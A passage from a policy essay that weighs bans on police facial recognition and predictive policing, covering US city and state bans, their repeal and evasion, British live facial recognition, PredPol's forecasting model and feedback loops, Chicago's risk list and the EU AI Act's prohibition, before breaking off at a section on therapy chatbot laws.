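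Selinger and Hartzog (2020), in *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology*, argue that the problems would remain if the software became completely accurate, and might get worse, because those in power would want to use it more often. People might stay away from protests or places of worship for fear of ending up on a government list. Police could easily use minor offences as a pretext for watching journalists or whistleblowers. Selinger and Hartzog quote Robert Williams as saying he would object to police keeping his daughters' faces in a database even if the technology became accurate.

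Fingerprints are also unique to each person, but police can't collect them from a crowd. A camera can record hundreds of faces from a distance without anyone noticing, and a person who covers their face often attracts more attention than one who wears gloves. Face databases are also larger. According to a government report that Selinger and Hartzog cite, the FBI could search about 640 million photographs, including driving-licence and passport pictures, but held only 145 million fingerprint records.

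Technical progress has made this argument stronger. Grother added his 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people and searched it with later pictures of himself. Algorithms from about 2023 ranked his portrait first, with a high score, even when he wore sunglasses or had turned his head 60 degrees. By 2026, algorithms could do this from a photograph in full profile. Better software protects people like Dillon from false matches, but it also makes it harder for anyone to walk through a city unidentified.

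The Security Industry Association's *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021), which the trade body updated in July 2026, says many calls for restrictions rest mainly on the claim that the technology is inaccurate, particularly for women and minorities. Many did, and evidence of better accuracy is a fair answer to them, but it doesn't address the objection of people who don't want to be identified correctly either.

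Consent doesn't solve the problem either. American citizens entering the country can decline a face scan, and the government deletes their photographs within hours if they accept. But there is no practical way to ask everyone who walks past a street camera. In *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, Selinger and Hartzog (2019) add that people can't judge the risks to themselves well enough to make a meaningful choice, and that anonymity is partly a collective interest. If most people let cameras identify them, the few who refuse stand out.

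The anonymity argument is strongest against systems that scan everyone. It is weaker against a single search for a murder suspect under a warrant, which leaves everyone else in the street as anonymous as before. Hartzog argues in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that even benign uses get people accustomed to the technology, that American law then speeds up the slide towards mass surveillance, and that a ban is therefore the only appropriate response.

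The evidence is mixed on whether allowing police to search for particular suspects leads to live scanning. Police in New Orleans did move from one to the other, but Detroit tightened its rules. Montana requires a warrant for searches and bans continuous surveillance entirely. If that distinction lasts, a legislature can stop mass scanning and still let police use facial recognition in murder investigations.

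A full assessment also has to include what people would lose under a ban. The Federation's examples include New Delhi police using facial recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children, and a tool that helps American investigators find child victims of sex trafficking. Selinger and Hartzog conclude that society would be better off without the technology altogether, but they devote much more of their argument to its dangers than to such uses.

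### What cities, states and companies did

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors passed the first ban in May 2019. It exempts the federally controlled parts of the airport and port. Selinger and Hartzog counted 13 cities with bans by August 2020, including Oakland, Boston and Portland, Maine. Many of these cities passed their bans in the months around the Black Lives Matter protests, when police surveillance of protesters was in the news.

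About 18 cities had bans by the end of 2020, five more passed them in 2021, and none did in 2022 or 2023. In April 2026 Yu and Wessler put the total at "more than 20" cities and other jurisdictions, so the total has hardly changed in almost five years. Counts vary depending on whether they include counties, temporary bans and bans with wide exceptions, but these differences are too small to explain the slowdown.

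State legislatures mostly chose narrower rules. California, Oregon and New Hampshire stopped police from using facial recognition with body cameras, although California's rule has since expired. Vermont in 2020 and Maine in 2021 went further and forbade most police use. Maine's police may still ask the FBI or the state's motor vehicle bureau to run a search if they have probable cause in a serious case, which makes the law similar to a licence.

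In September 2026, a committee of the Maui County Council voted seven to one for safeguards on licence-plate readers but postponed a bill on facial recognition, which the local police had not yet deployed (Maui Now, *Maui Council panel advances license plate reader bill*, 2026). A ban is easiest before deployment, because police have no contracts to cancel and no investigations that rely on the software. But there are also no local victims to persuade councillors that a ban is urgent.

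Some efforts to ban facial recognition have shifted to private businesses. Portland, Oregon, banned its use in shops and other private places open to the public in 2020. *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026) reports that by August 2026 a similar bill in New York City had the support of the mayor's administration and a majority of the council. Madison Square Garden has used the technology to keep out lawyers who were suing it. This use depends on the software working properly, since the owner would gain nothing by excluding the wrong people.

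Federal regulators have also barred a single company, the Rite Aid pharmacy chain, from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. Rite Aid had used the technology to spot suspected shoplifters between 2012 and 2020. Its staff confronted customers on the basis of false matches, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federation reports that the errors fell disproportionately on customers in non-white neighbourhoods, partly because Rite Aid had put most of the systems there. A ban like this punishes a company that failed to apply safeguards, and leaves other shops free to use the same software.

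Three large technology companies announced their own restrictions in June 2020. IBM said it would leave the facial recognition business, Amazon stopped selling its software to police for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until the country had a strong national law grounded in human rights. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. Congress has not passed the law Microsoft set as its condition. Despite its announced exit, IBM took a contract in 2023 to build a biometrics system for the British government that includes facial matching.

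Police could still get facial recognition after these decisions. Clearview did not join the moratorium, and according to the Federation it is now one of the suppliers that federal and local agencies use most. It had collected about three billion pictures from the internet by 2020 and now claims more than 70 billion. A voluntary moratorium limits only the companies that join it, so their customers can turn to other suppliers. The moratorium may still have slowed the technology's spread, since a police force that already bought computing services from Amazon could easily have added facial recognition.

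### Two repeals

New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, in an ordinance that also covered predictive policing. The city already had an extensive camera network, which it began building in late 2017 under a $40 million public safety plan. *Neighborhoods Watched*, a 2021 investigation by the local newsroom The Lens, described the network as a changing patchwork of tools maintained by city departments, semi-independent agencies and private nonprofits. The ban therefore governed only some of the organisations with cameras.

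In July 2022, when the city had one of the highest murder rates in the country, the council voted four to two to partly repeal the ban. Police could again use facial recognition to investigate listed violent offences, with a judge's approval. According to records that Politico published in 2023, police ran 15 searches between October 2022 and August 2023. Six produced a match, three of the matches were wrong, and police made one arrest. These searches are too few to show much about the software's accuracy, but they suggest that the repeal helped police against violent crime much less than its supporters had expected.

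Police were meanwhile getting facial recognition alerts from Project NOLA, a private nonprofit that runs cameras across the city. The Washington Post revealed in May 2025 that more than 200 of these cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist and sent any matches to officers' phones. The 2022 rules allowed a search for a particular suspect in a listed crime, with outside approval, but these cameras scanned everyone, and a private organisation decided whom to look for. The police superintendent had paused the alerts in April 2025, and a proposal to permit live recognition came before the council that summer.

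By Project NOLA's own count, the alerts had contributed to dozens of arrests. But the council had never approved the arrangement, and it could not weigh the benefits against the loss of anonymity because police left the alerts out of their reports on facial recognition. The conditions failed here as much as the original ban did. Neither a ban nor a requirement that a judge approve each search will have much effect if police can get live alerts from a private group without telling anyone.

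Virginia's ban lasted only a year. From July 2021 the state forbade local police to buy or use facial recognition unless the legislature specifically authorised it, which it did in 2022. The new law lists the permitted uses and bans real-time tracking of people in public. It also requires an algorithm to achieve at least 98% true positives in a NIST test, with little variation between demographic groups.

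A true positive is a correct match for someone in the database, so a 98% score means that the software misses few people. The score does not directly measure how often the software identifies an innocent person. The rest of the law partly makes up for this. Police may not treat a match as probable cause, and an operator who runs an unauthorised search commits a misdemeanour, which is a stronger deterrent than some bans contain.

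### How bans fail

The easiest way for police to get round a ban is to ask another agency to run the search. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had made at least five such requests since the city's ban, none of which produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, which banned the technology in 2020, obtained at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force. Boston's ordinance prohibits this practice.

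Private searches are harder to stop. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank's investigator sent a picture of the suspect to Crimedex, a mailing list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran it through facial recognition software and sent back her name. In two of the three counties, the investigator told police only that someone had "recognized" her. A ban on police use would not have prevented this. Boston's ordinance might not have either, because it exempts matches the city did not request. Anyone can now run such a search on websites like PimEyes, so police will probably receive more unsolicited names.

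Completely barring police from acting on facial recognition matches made by others would have drawbacks. If a shop sends police the name of a robber its software has identified, they can't easily disregard it. A more practical rule would require investigators to ask where an identification came from, tell the judge and the defendant, and find independent evidence before making an arrest. Even cities with a ban need this safeguard.

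A ban also needs consequences for people who break it. If an ordinance includes no fine, no right to sue and no rule to keep the evidence out of court, an officer who gets a useful match from a forbidden search risks little more than a reprimand. Victims can sue only if they find out about the search, so a right to sue works best alongside a duty to disclose searches.

Rising crime can lead lawmakers to reverse even a well-drafted ban. When a murder goes unsolved, the victim's family may ask why police did not use every available tool. The people who went to a protest because no camera would identify them don't know that they benefited from the ban, and no one can count them. A council will therefore hear more about a ban's drawbacks than about its benefits, though this doesn't show that New Orleans or Virginia was wrong to reverse its decision.

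Councils would have an easier decision if they knew how much crime facial recognition prevents, but police forces usually publish numbers of searches or arrests instead. Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State* counts more than 22,000 searches by New York police between 2016 and 2019. These years don't seem to match the period in which the police made their 2,878 arrests, so dividing arrests by searches would be misleading. Some of those suspects would also have been caught anyway, and an arrest is not a conviction. A better test would compare crime and clearance rates before and after a ban with those in similar cities that had none. Even this would be difficult, because many of the bans came in 2020, when the pandemic and the protests changed both crime and policing.

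### Federal agencies

City and state bans don't bind federal agents working there. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses facial recognition to identify people and determine their immigration status. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that ICE officers had a phone app for this, called Mobile Fortify. The Federation warns that a false match could lead to the detention or deportation of an American citizen. Police in a criminal case normally have to persuade a prosecutor and a court before they can hold someone for long, but an immigration officer may act on a match within minutes.

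Versions of a bill to stop federal use of facial recognition have been before Congress since June 2020. Its sponsors reintroduced it on 25 September 2026, according to *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026). It would prohibit federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and make some grants to states conditional on similar bans. The grant conditions matter because most American police officers work for states, counties and cities. They would also put pressure on places that prefer to require a warrant, whose police might have to give up searches that their own legislature had approved.

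### Britain's watchlists

British police forces openly use live facial recognition, which the EU prohibits apart from listed exceptions. They load a watchlist, such as a list of people wanted by the courts, into a camera system, often mounted on a van. The software compares each passing face with the list. If it flags a possible match, an officer looks at the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. Police put up signs and delete the biometric data of people who don't match.

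In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The judges did not object to the technology itself, and police forces responded with more detailed policies.

London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025. Its cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts. Eight of the ten involved Black people, which justifies checking for bias, though ten cases are too few to measure it. A false alert in London does less damage than in many American cases, because the officer can usually check the person's identity on the spot.

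These figures are good evidence against the claim that live recognition must produce many wrongful arrests. They also show the scale of the anonymity problem, since police scanned roughly 3,300 faces for each arrest. Nearly all of those people had done nothing to attract police attention. Deleting their data prevents officers from building a record of their movements, but people have to trust police to keep deleting it and to limit the watchlist to serious cases. The Federation mentions another hundred or so arrests in London with fixed cameras, including one of a suspected kidnapper. Fixed cameras are more convenient for police than vans, but they also make it easier for occasional scanning to become permanent.

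Safeguards need maintenance as well, because better algorithms don't benefit the public until police install them. In late 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory published a test of the software that police use to search their national database of photographs. The test covered retrospective searches, not live cameras. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* called the findings on bias "worrying results". Police were using a version from 2020, although the manufacturer had updated the software several times since.

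British police introduced live facial recognition without a dedicated statute, relying on common-law powers and general laws on data protection, human rights and equality. The Home Office opened a consultation on a specific legal framework in December 2025. *Councils call for more regulation amid facial recognition rollout* (Peters, 2026) reports that nine months later, councils across England were calling for more regulation while making more use of the technology themselves. The EU's approach requires a national law before police can start using live recognition, whereas British police can continue under rules they largely wrote themselves until Parliament legislates.

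### Facial recognition and the six tests

A ban on police use of facial recognition cannot be justified by a lack of legitimate value alone. Retrospective searches and live cameras have both helped police find dangerous people, although nobody has measured the benefit well. A case for a ban therefore has to rest on the other tests of principle, which give different results for the two uses.

A retrospective search for a suspect in a specific crime causes harm mainly through errors. Jacksonville's sheriff's office wrongly arrested one man, who lost his job, his home and custody of his children during three months in jail. Requiring corroborating evidence, a warrant and disclosure to the defendant should prevent most such cases if police comply, and a judge can check that they do. Where police comply reliably, a licence seems better than a ban. For a department that has already ignored its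 own rules, a moratorium would be reasonable until it can show that it follows them. The main exception is a search of protest footage to identify everyone present, which threatens anonymity even though it happens after the event.

Live scanning of crowds does harm even when it works, and the safeguards address only part of that harm. A short operation with a small watchlist affects fewer people than permanent cameras, but while it lasts, nobody can pass anonymously. The harm may also be hard to reverse even if a city switches its cameras off, because people can't change their faces if a database of them leaks or a later government uses it for something else. The case for a ban is much stronger here, with exceptions for emergencies such as a kidnapping. This is a judgment about how much anonymity is worth, and someone who puts a high value on London's 962 arrests could reasonably disagree.

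Legislatures can define both uses quite narrowly. Montana's ban on continuous surveillance and Boston's ordinance are clear enough for a police department to know what it may not do, although it can still be unclear whether they cover product features that combine several functions.

City bans on facial recognition do worse on enforcement than on the other test of workability. A ban on owning a live system is fairly easy to enforce, but inspectors find it much harder to detect an informal request to another force or an alert on an officer's phone. A city can reduce this problem by extending the ban to information from outside sources, requiring disclosure of facial recognition use in every prosecution and letting people sue over violations. Only Congress or the federal courts, however, can restrain federal agents.

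## Bans on predictive policing

Several American cities banned predictive policing and facial recognition in the same ordinance. Critics of predictive policing argue that the forecasts are poor and repeat the bias in police records, though studies testing this have produced conflicting results. Critics also argue that police should not treat someone as a suspect because of a statistical prediction, however accurate it is.

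### From records to patrols and lists

The best-known place-based product came from PredPol, a company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Its software divided a city into squares about 500 feet wide and forecast crimes such as burglary and car theft in each. The method comes from seismology, where one earthquake raises the chance of others nearby. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the expected rate of crime in square n at time t as:

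λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the square's background rate, which the software estimates from the past year's records. The sum adds extra risk for each earlier crime in the square, where tᵢ is the time of that crime. On average each crime leads directly to θ more, and ω sets how quickly the extra risk fades. A burglary therefore raises the square's score for a while, and then the score falls back towards the background rate.

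In Los Angeles, the software ranked the squares every morning and put the top 20 on a map for each shift. When officers had no calls to answer, they drove to these squares and decided for themselves what to do there. The formula uses no information about individuals.

Chicago's Strategic Subject List named people instead. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the model for the city's police. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version, from March 2013, for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The model used records of people whom police had arrested together. For each person, it counted the fellow arrestees who later became homicide victims, and the victims among those arrestees' own fellow arrestees. Recent arrests counted for more, and each additional link raised the score by more than the one before. Staff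 at police headquarters reviewed the results and sent district commanders a list of 426 people.

The score estimated a person's risk of being killed, but police regarded everyone on the list as a "person of interest". *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) describes how a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence, to warn him not to commit any more crimes.

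### How patrols can confirm a forecast

Suppose two districts, A and B, have the same amount of crime, and police have one patrol. Each day they choose a district at random, with probability proportional to its recorded crimes. The patrol records any crime it finds, which affects the next day's choice. By chance, A starts with six records and B with four. A then gets the patrol on 60% of days, so it tends to produce 60% of the new records, which keeps its share at about 60%. More data doesn't correct the imbalance, because the patrol records crime only in the district it visits.

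Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed this process mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. When the two districts have equal crime, the long-run division of patrols is random, with odds that depend only on the starting records. If A starts with six records and the other district with four, A has about a 75% chance of permanently getting more than half of the patrols. If each starts with one record, every possible division is equally likely.

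A small real difference in crime rates makes the misallocation of patrols worse. If a patrol finds crime on 10% of its visits to area A and 11% of its visits to area B, B eventually gets every patrol, though its fair share, in proportion to crime, is about 52%.

These results assume that all the records come from patrols, but residents also report crimes, wherever the patrol is. If the forecast gives equal weight to residents' reports and patrols' discoveries, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B about 54% of the patrols in the second example, which is an error of one or two percentage points rather than a runaway loop. The error is larger when crime rates differ more. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's own algorithm, it remained prone to feedback even with many reports from residents.

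They also found a remedy, which is to discard records of the crimes patrols discover, in proportion to each district's share of patrols. If district A gets 90% of the patrols, police delete 90% of the records of crimes that patrols discover there, and 10% of those from district B. In the simulations, this brought the forecasts back to roughly the true crime rates. The remedy may not work if residents of one district call the police less often than residents of the other, because their reports would then be misleading too.

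Lum and Isaac tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes in Oakland, California. Surveys suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other places. The algorithm would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, it predicted with increasing confidence that most of the city's crime was in those places.

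PredPol's chief executive replied that the company did not forecast drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively (Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). This is a good objection to the size of the Oakland result. People whose cars are stolen usually call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, so the loop should be much weaker for car theft. Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that any police data will reflect differences in how much crime people report and police record. The study used drug crime because health surveys provide an independent measure of it, which is hard to find for burglary.

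Banning predictive policing software reduces bias only if police replace it with something less biased. Police analysts work from the same records as the software, so their choices have the same problem. PredPol's founders found that arrest rates for people of colour in Los Angeles were about the same whether the software or analysts chose the squares to patrol, according to the technology news site The Markup (2021). *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared forecasting software with ordinary hot-spot policing, which concentrates patrols where recorded crime is high, over 300 simulated days in Baltimore. The software was more accurate and on average less biased, but its bias grew faster, so it might have become the more biased of the two in a longer simulation.

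### Why most people on a list are false alarms

The rarity of serious crime is a further problem for person-based systems. Suppose that 1% of a group of 10,000 people will commit a violent offence, and that a test is right 90% of the time for both those who will and those who won't. It correctly flags 90 of the 100 future offenders and wrongly flags 990 of the other 9,900 people. Only about 8% of the 1,080 people flagged will offend.

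For half of the flags to be correct, the test would have to clear about 99.1% of the people who won't offend. Better models can help, but a model with high accuracy can still produce a list made up mostly of people who won't offend.

In Chicago, three of the 426 people on the list became homicide victims the following year. That is 0.7%, compared with about 0.003% of residents without a criminal record. The people on the list were at unusually high risk, but more than 99% of them were still alive a year later. The developers reported that a later version did much better, with 29% of the 400 highest-ranked people involved in gun violence within 18 months. This figure appears to include victims as well as offenders, so it doesn't mean 29% shot someone.

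How much the errors matter depends on what police do with the list. Saunders and colleagues point out that false alarms are a small problem if the response is harmless and cheap, but a huge one if it is invasive. An unnecessary offer of job training is easier to ignore than a home visit from a police commander, which McDaniel received.

### Whether forecasting reduces crime

Mohler and colleagues compared predictive policing software with analysts in a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, both the software and an analyst chose map squares to patrol, and a random draw decided whose squares went to the officers, who did not know there were two sources. Over 510 days, the software's squares contained 4.2% of the burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles on the days officers used them, while the analysts' squares contained 2.2% on their days. Both did better than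 chance, since the squares covered about 1% of the land or less, and the software clearly did better than the analysts.

Mohler and colleagues also reported that patrols using the software cut crime by 7.4%, while patrols using the analysts' squares had no significant effect. The 7.4% is a regression estimate that compares average patrol time with none, not the software's days with the analysts' days. On the software's days, there was about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes that officers spent in the squares.

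But nobody randomised the patrol time. Officers visited the squares when they had no calls to answer, so a day with little crime would have left them more time for visits. That could produce at least part of the pattern even if the patrols prevented nothing. The difference between the software's estimated effect and the analysts' could also easily be due to chance.

In a randomised trial in the Foothill division, police recorded 346 of these crimes on the 62 days when they used the software's squares, and 347 on the 62 days when they used the analyst's. The trial did not show that using the software instead of an analyst reduced crime, though it was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Two of the trial's authors had co-founded PredPol, and three others sat on its advisory board.

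In a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, by contrast, Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood found that forecasting did not reduce property crime compared with the usual hot-spot maps. In *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, they suggested that the programme might not work, that the trial might have been too small, or that some districts might not have carried it out properly. Because of the last two possibilities, the trial doesn't refute the Los Angeles result, but it doesn't independently support that result either.

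Saunders and colleagues could not randomly assign people to Chicago's list, so they compared the people on it with similar people who were not. Being on the list made no detectable difference to whether someone was shot or killed. But it made them 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though this estimate is based on only nine arrests. Police told the researchers that after a shooting they looked through the list for suspects, even though the model behind it estimated who might be killed.

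The evaluation is weaker evidence about what a good programme could do, because Chicago gave commanders almost no guidance on how to help the people on their lists. Commanders did not mention the list in more than two thirds of the 48 presentations that Saunders and colleagues observed at police management meetings. Most districts just told officers to contact the people on it.

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports that in Plainfield, New Jersey, 0.6% of PredPol's forecasts of robbery or serious assault matched a reported crime, as did 0.1% of its burglary forecasts. Such forecasts are often hard to check, because if police patrol a square where crime was forecast and none happens, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have prevented the crime. Plainfield's police paid for the software in 2018 but hardly used it, so almost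 none of the forecasts affected patrols.

These percentages sound worse than they are, because the software made 80 forecasts a day in a city with just over one relevant crime a day. If each crime had matched exactly one forecast, only 1.4% of the forecasts would have been right. The share of crimes that the software predicted is more informative, and it was 10%, or 34 out of 336. The Markup called this slightly better than throwing darts at a map. The 10% can't be compared directly with the 4.2% in Los Angeles, because the squares covered a different share of each city. For a police chief, it is more relevant to compare the software with the officers' own knowledge. The chief in Elgin, Illinois, which gave up the software, wrote that many officers thought they could make similar predictions themselves.

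Recent work has not settled whether forecasting reduces crime. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 review from the R Street Institute, describes careful place-based forecasting as an extension of hot-spot policing, which has strong evidence behind it, but calls the results of other applications more mixed. That seems fair, but the evidence for hot-spot policing supports sending patrols to high-crime places, which police can do without buying a forecast.

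### Three local bans

In 2011, Santa Cruz, California, became one of the first cities to adopt predictive policing, and the software company PredPol was based there. A new police chief, Andy Mills, stopped using the software in 2017. In June 2020, the city council voted unanimously to ban the practice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing*. Mills thought forecasting could have been effective if police had used it to solve problems together with residents, but they had used it purely for enforcement.

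The city's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance* bans the technology unless the council makes certain findings and approves it by resolution. According to Government Technology, the council must find, among other things, that the technology is supported by validated, peer-reviewed research and "will not perpetuate bias". The ordinance is therefore closer to a moratorium than to a permanent ban, although a lawyer for the ACLU called it "ironclad".

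PredPol supported the ordinance, and its chief executive said the software already met the conditions. The company could cite the Los Angeles trial, published in a peer-reviewed journal, as partial support. The condition on bias is much harder to meet, because nobody can guarantee that a system trained on police records won't perpetuate bias. In practice, the ban will probably last as long as the council wants it to.

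New Orleans banned predictive policing along with facial recognition in December 2020. The city's police had used software from the data company Palantir to identify people at risk of gun violence, but that arrangement ended in 2018, after the news site The Verge revealed it. In January 2021, Oakland also prohibited the city from using predictive policing technology (Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64*, 2021).

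Santa Cruz's ban on predictive policing is a poor test of whether bans work. The city's police had already gone three years without the software when the council banned it, so the ban took nothing away from them and they had little reason to evade it. Their compliance doesn't show much about whether police who valued the software would comply. New Orleans's ban on facial recognition was a harder test because police wanted the technology, and the council partly repealed the ban within two years.

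Such a ban can still be useful, because a future police chief who wants to buy forecasting software in Santa Cruz has to persuade the council in public first. That matters because products return under new names. When Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, a larger company, SoundThinking, hired its engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product of its own.

These bans are hard to define precisely, though police departments have had little reason to exploit that. If θ in PredPol's formula is zero, the forecast is just a map of where crimes happened over the past year, and police analysts have drawn such maps for decades. A ban on using data to predict where crimes will occur could, read literally, forbid an analyst to put pins in a map, while a ban that covers only "algorithms" may miss a spreadsheet that makes the same forecast. A ban on lists of named people whom police expect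 to offend is easier to define.

### What the EU prohibits

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence based "solely" on profiling the person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their likely behaviour. The ban doesn't apply to a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

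Police may not use software that predicts a man will commit burglary because of his age, debts and address. If a witness has seen him climbing out of a window, however, police may use software to help them analyse that evidence.

Most place-based forecasting falls outside the ban because it assesses areas rather than people. A system that raised someone's individual score because they lived in a high-crime area would be different, since it would be profiling that person.

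Chicago's list might also have fallen outside the ban, because its first version predicted who would be killed and Article 5(1)(d) covers only predictions of who will offend. The Act treats police tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim as high-risk instead of banning them. Police in Chicago used the same score to look for suspects, so a ban that depends on what a model officially predicts can miss how officers use it. An authority could argue that such use amounts to predicting offences, but only if it knew about the use.

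The word "solely" gives police less room to escape the ban than its critics fear. They worry that having an officer approve each score would be enough, but the word refers to what the assessment is based on, regardless of who signs it. A burglary prediction that an officer approves without adding any evidence is still based on profiling alone. Under the Commission's guidelines, any other element should likewise be substantial and meaningful before it takes a system outside the ban.

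Police could probably avoid the ban more easily by adding a fact to the model. Suppose the software also uses the man's conviction for theft six years ago. The conviction is objective and verifiable, so police could argue that the prediction no longer rests solely on profiling, even though the conviction is weak evidence that he is planning a burglary now. The Act seems to provide for such systems, because its high-risk list includes police tools that assess the risk of offending "not solely" on the basis of profiling. A court will have to decide how much the additional facts must contribute to the prediction.

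Human review may also be worthless even when it isn't meant to evade a ban, because an officer who doesn't understand a score can't tell when it is wrong. Headquarters staff in Chicago reviewed the first list and changed some of the names. Chicago spent ten years and $3.8 million in federal grants on the list and its successor, yet officers lacked proper training in the models, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Releases Advisory on the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models*.

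A tighter rule would forbid police to predict that a person will offend unless they already had reasonable suspicion about a specific crime. This would end the argument over how much one old conviction adds. But it would also rule out some uses that legislators evidently wanted to keep, such as assessing whether a violent partner is likely to attack again. In those cases past offences are informative, and the potential victim may need protection quickly.

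### The dispute in Britain

The AI Act doesn't bind British police, and Parliament has not passed a similar ban. Amnesty International UK called for a ban on both place-based and person-based systems in its 2025 report *Automated Racism*. In August 2025 the government instead announced an initial £4 million for an AI-assisted map of England and Wales that by 2030 should forecast where crime will happen.

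Police use of AI has continued to grow in 2026. IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) reports plans for a national hub to speed up investigations and automate paperwork, which could free up 3,000 officers. Neither task involves forecasting crime, but police are already trialling that too, according to SPRITE+'s *Policing and AI*. West Midlands Police has a model that predicts knife crime. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites this model as an example and notes that there is little research on the accuracy of predictive crime maps.

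UK police forces plan to share far more intelligence with each other and are developing tools with Palantir to analyse sensitive data (Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK*, 2026). Shared data can help detectives follow a suspect across county borders. It would also make it much easier for a government to build a national list of predicted offenders.

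The civil liberties group Liberty asks for less than Amnesty does. Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for independent tests before police use any AI system on the public, continuous monitoring, a right to challenge AI-assisted decisions, and a ban on systems found to be unsafe or discriminatory. These rules would put the burden of proof on police, who have the data. They would probably stop a product that performed as PredPol's did in Plainfield, if the regulator required a real benefit. But an accurate, well-audited list of likely offenders might pass, and someone who objects to such lists in principle would want to ban that one too.

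### Poor predictions or unjust ones

If the objection is that the predictions are poor, the ban should end when they improve. Santa Cruz's conditions follow that logic, which is reasonable for place-based software because practical safeguards are available. A council could limit the forecasts to crimes that victims usually report, require police to correct for where they patrol, and compare the results with an analyst's map. It could also forbid officers to treat someone's presence in a high-risk square as a reason to stop them.

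Better models would not solve every practical problem. In "Against Predictive Optimization", Angelina Wang and colleagues criticise the use of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their futures. They describe seven recurring flaws. Better data might reduce one of them, unequal accuracy across groups. Another is that a good prediction doesn't show which intervention would help. Chicago's police knew that the people on their list were in unusual danger, but had no plan to keep them alive. People also find it hard to contest a prediction about a crime that has not happened, because they have no alibi or similar evidence to offer.

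The objection from injustice applies however accurate the model is. A person-based system predicts what someone will do from how other people with similar records behaved, and police then treat that person accordingly. Suppose that 90% of people with a certain score go on to commit a violent crime. A man with that score may belong to the other 10%, and even if he doesn't, he hasn't committed the crime yet and could still decide not to. If police follow him or question his employer, he is harmed because of what other people did. Chicago's inspector general made a related complaint about the city's reliance on arrest records, which in effect punished people for crimes they had not been convicted of (KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*).

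One objection to these bans is that police have always acted on probabilities. Saunders and colleagues cite the legal scholar Michael Tonry's argument that prediction is less troubling in policing than elsewhere in criminal justice, because police must use scarce resources well and a judge reviews their decisions before anyone is punished. But judges see only the cases that reach court, so they don't review a year of extra stops and home visits that never lead to a charge. Ordinary suspicion also differs from prediction because it rests on evidence about what the suspect did, which the suspect can answer.

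The injustice also depends on how the prediction is used. If a charity used the same score to offer young men counselling or help moving house, few of them would have reason to complain, provided they could refuse and police never saw the list. It is hard to keep the list from police when they run the programme themselves, as the Chicago case shows.

The case for a permanent ban is strongest where police use predictions about individuals to decide whom to watch, stop or question, without evidence connecting those people to a crime. The argument in principle is strong because the harm remains even when the system works, and the ban can be defined fairly narrowly. Detecting violations is harder. An inspector can find a contract for scoring software but may not learn that a detective has consulted a list meant for social workers. A rule that keeps such lists off police computers would be easier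 to check than one that requires officers to ignore them.

The evidence supports placing conditions on place-based forecasting more than banning it. A city that finds the software does no better than its own analysts can stop paying for it, as Santa Cruz's police did three years before the city council banned it.

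## AI in therapy and prescribing: prohibition and supervised use compared

Three American states passed laws on therapy chatbots that took effect in 2025. Utah's, in May, allows the chatbots on conditions, while Nevada's, in July, and Illinois's, in August, ban them. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists five more states with bans, namely Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. For AI companions, which people also use for comfort, conditions are more common. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, found twelve laws in eleven states that require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to refer users in crisis to help.

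### The bans in Illinois and Nevada

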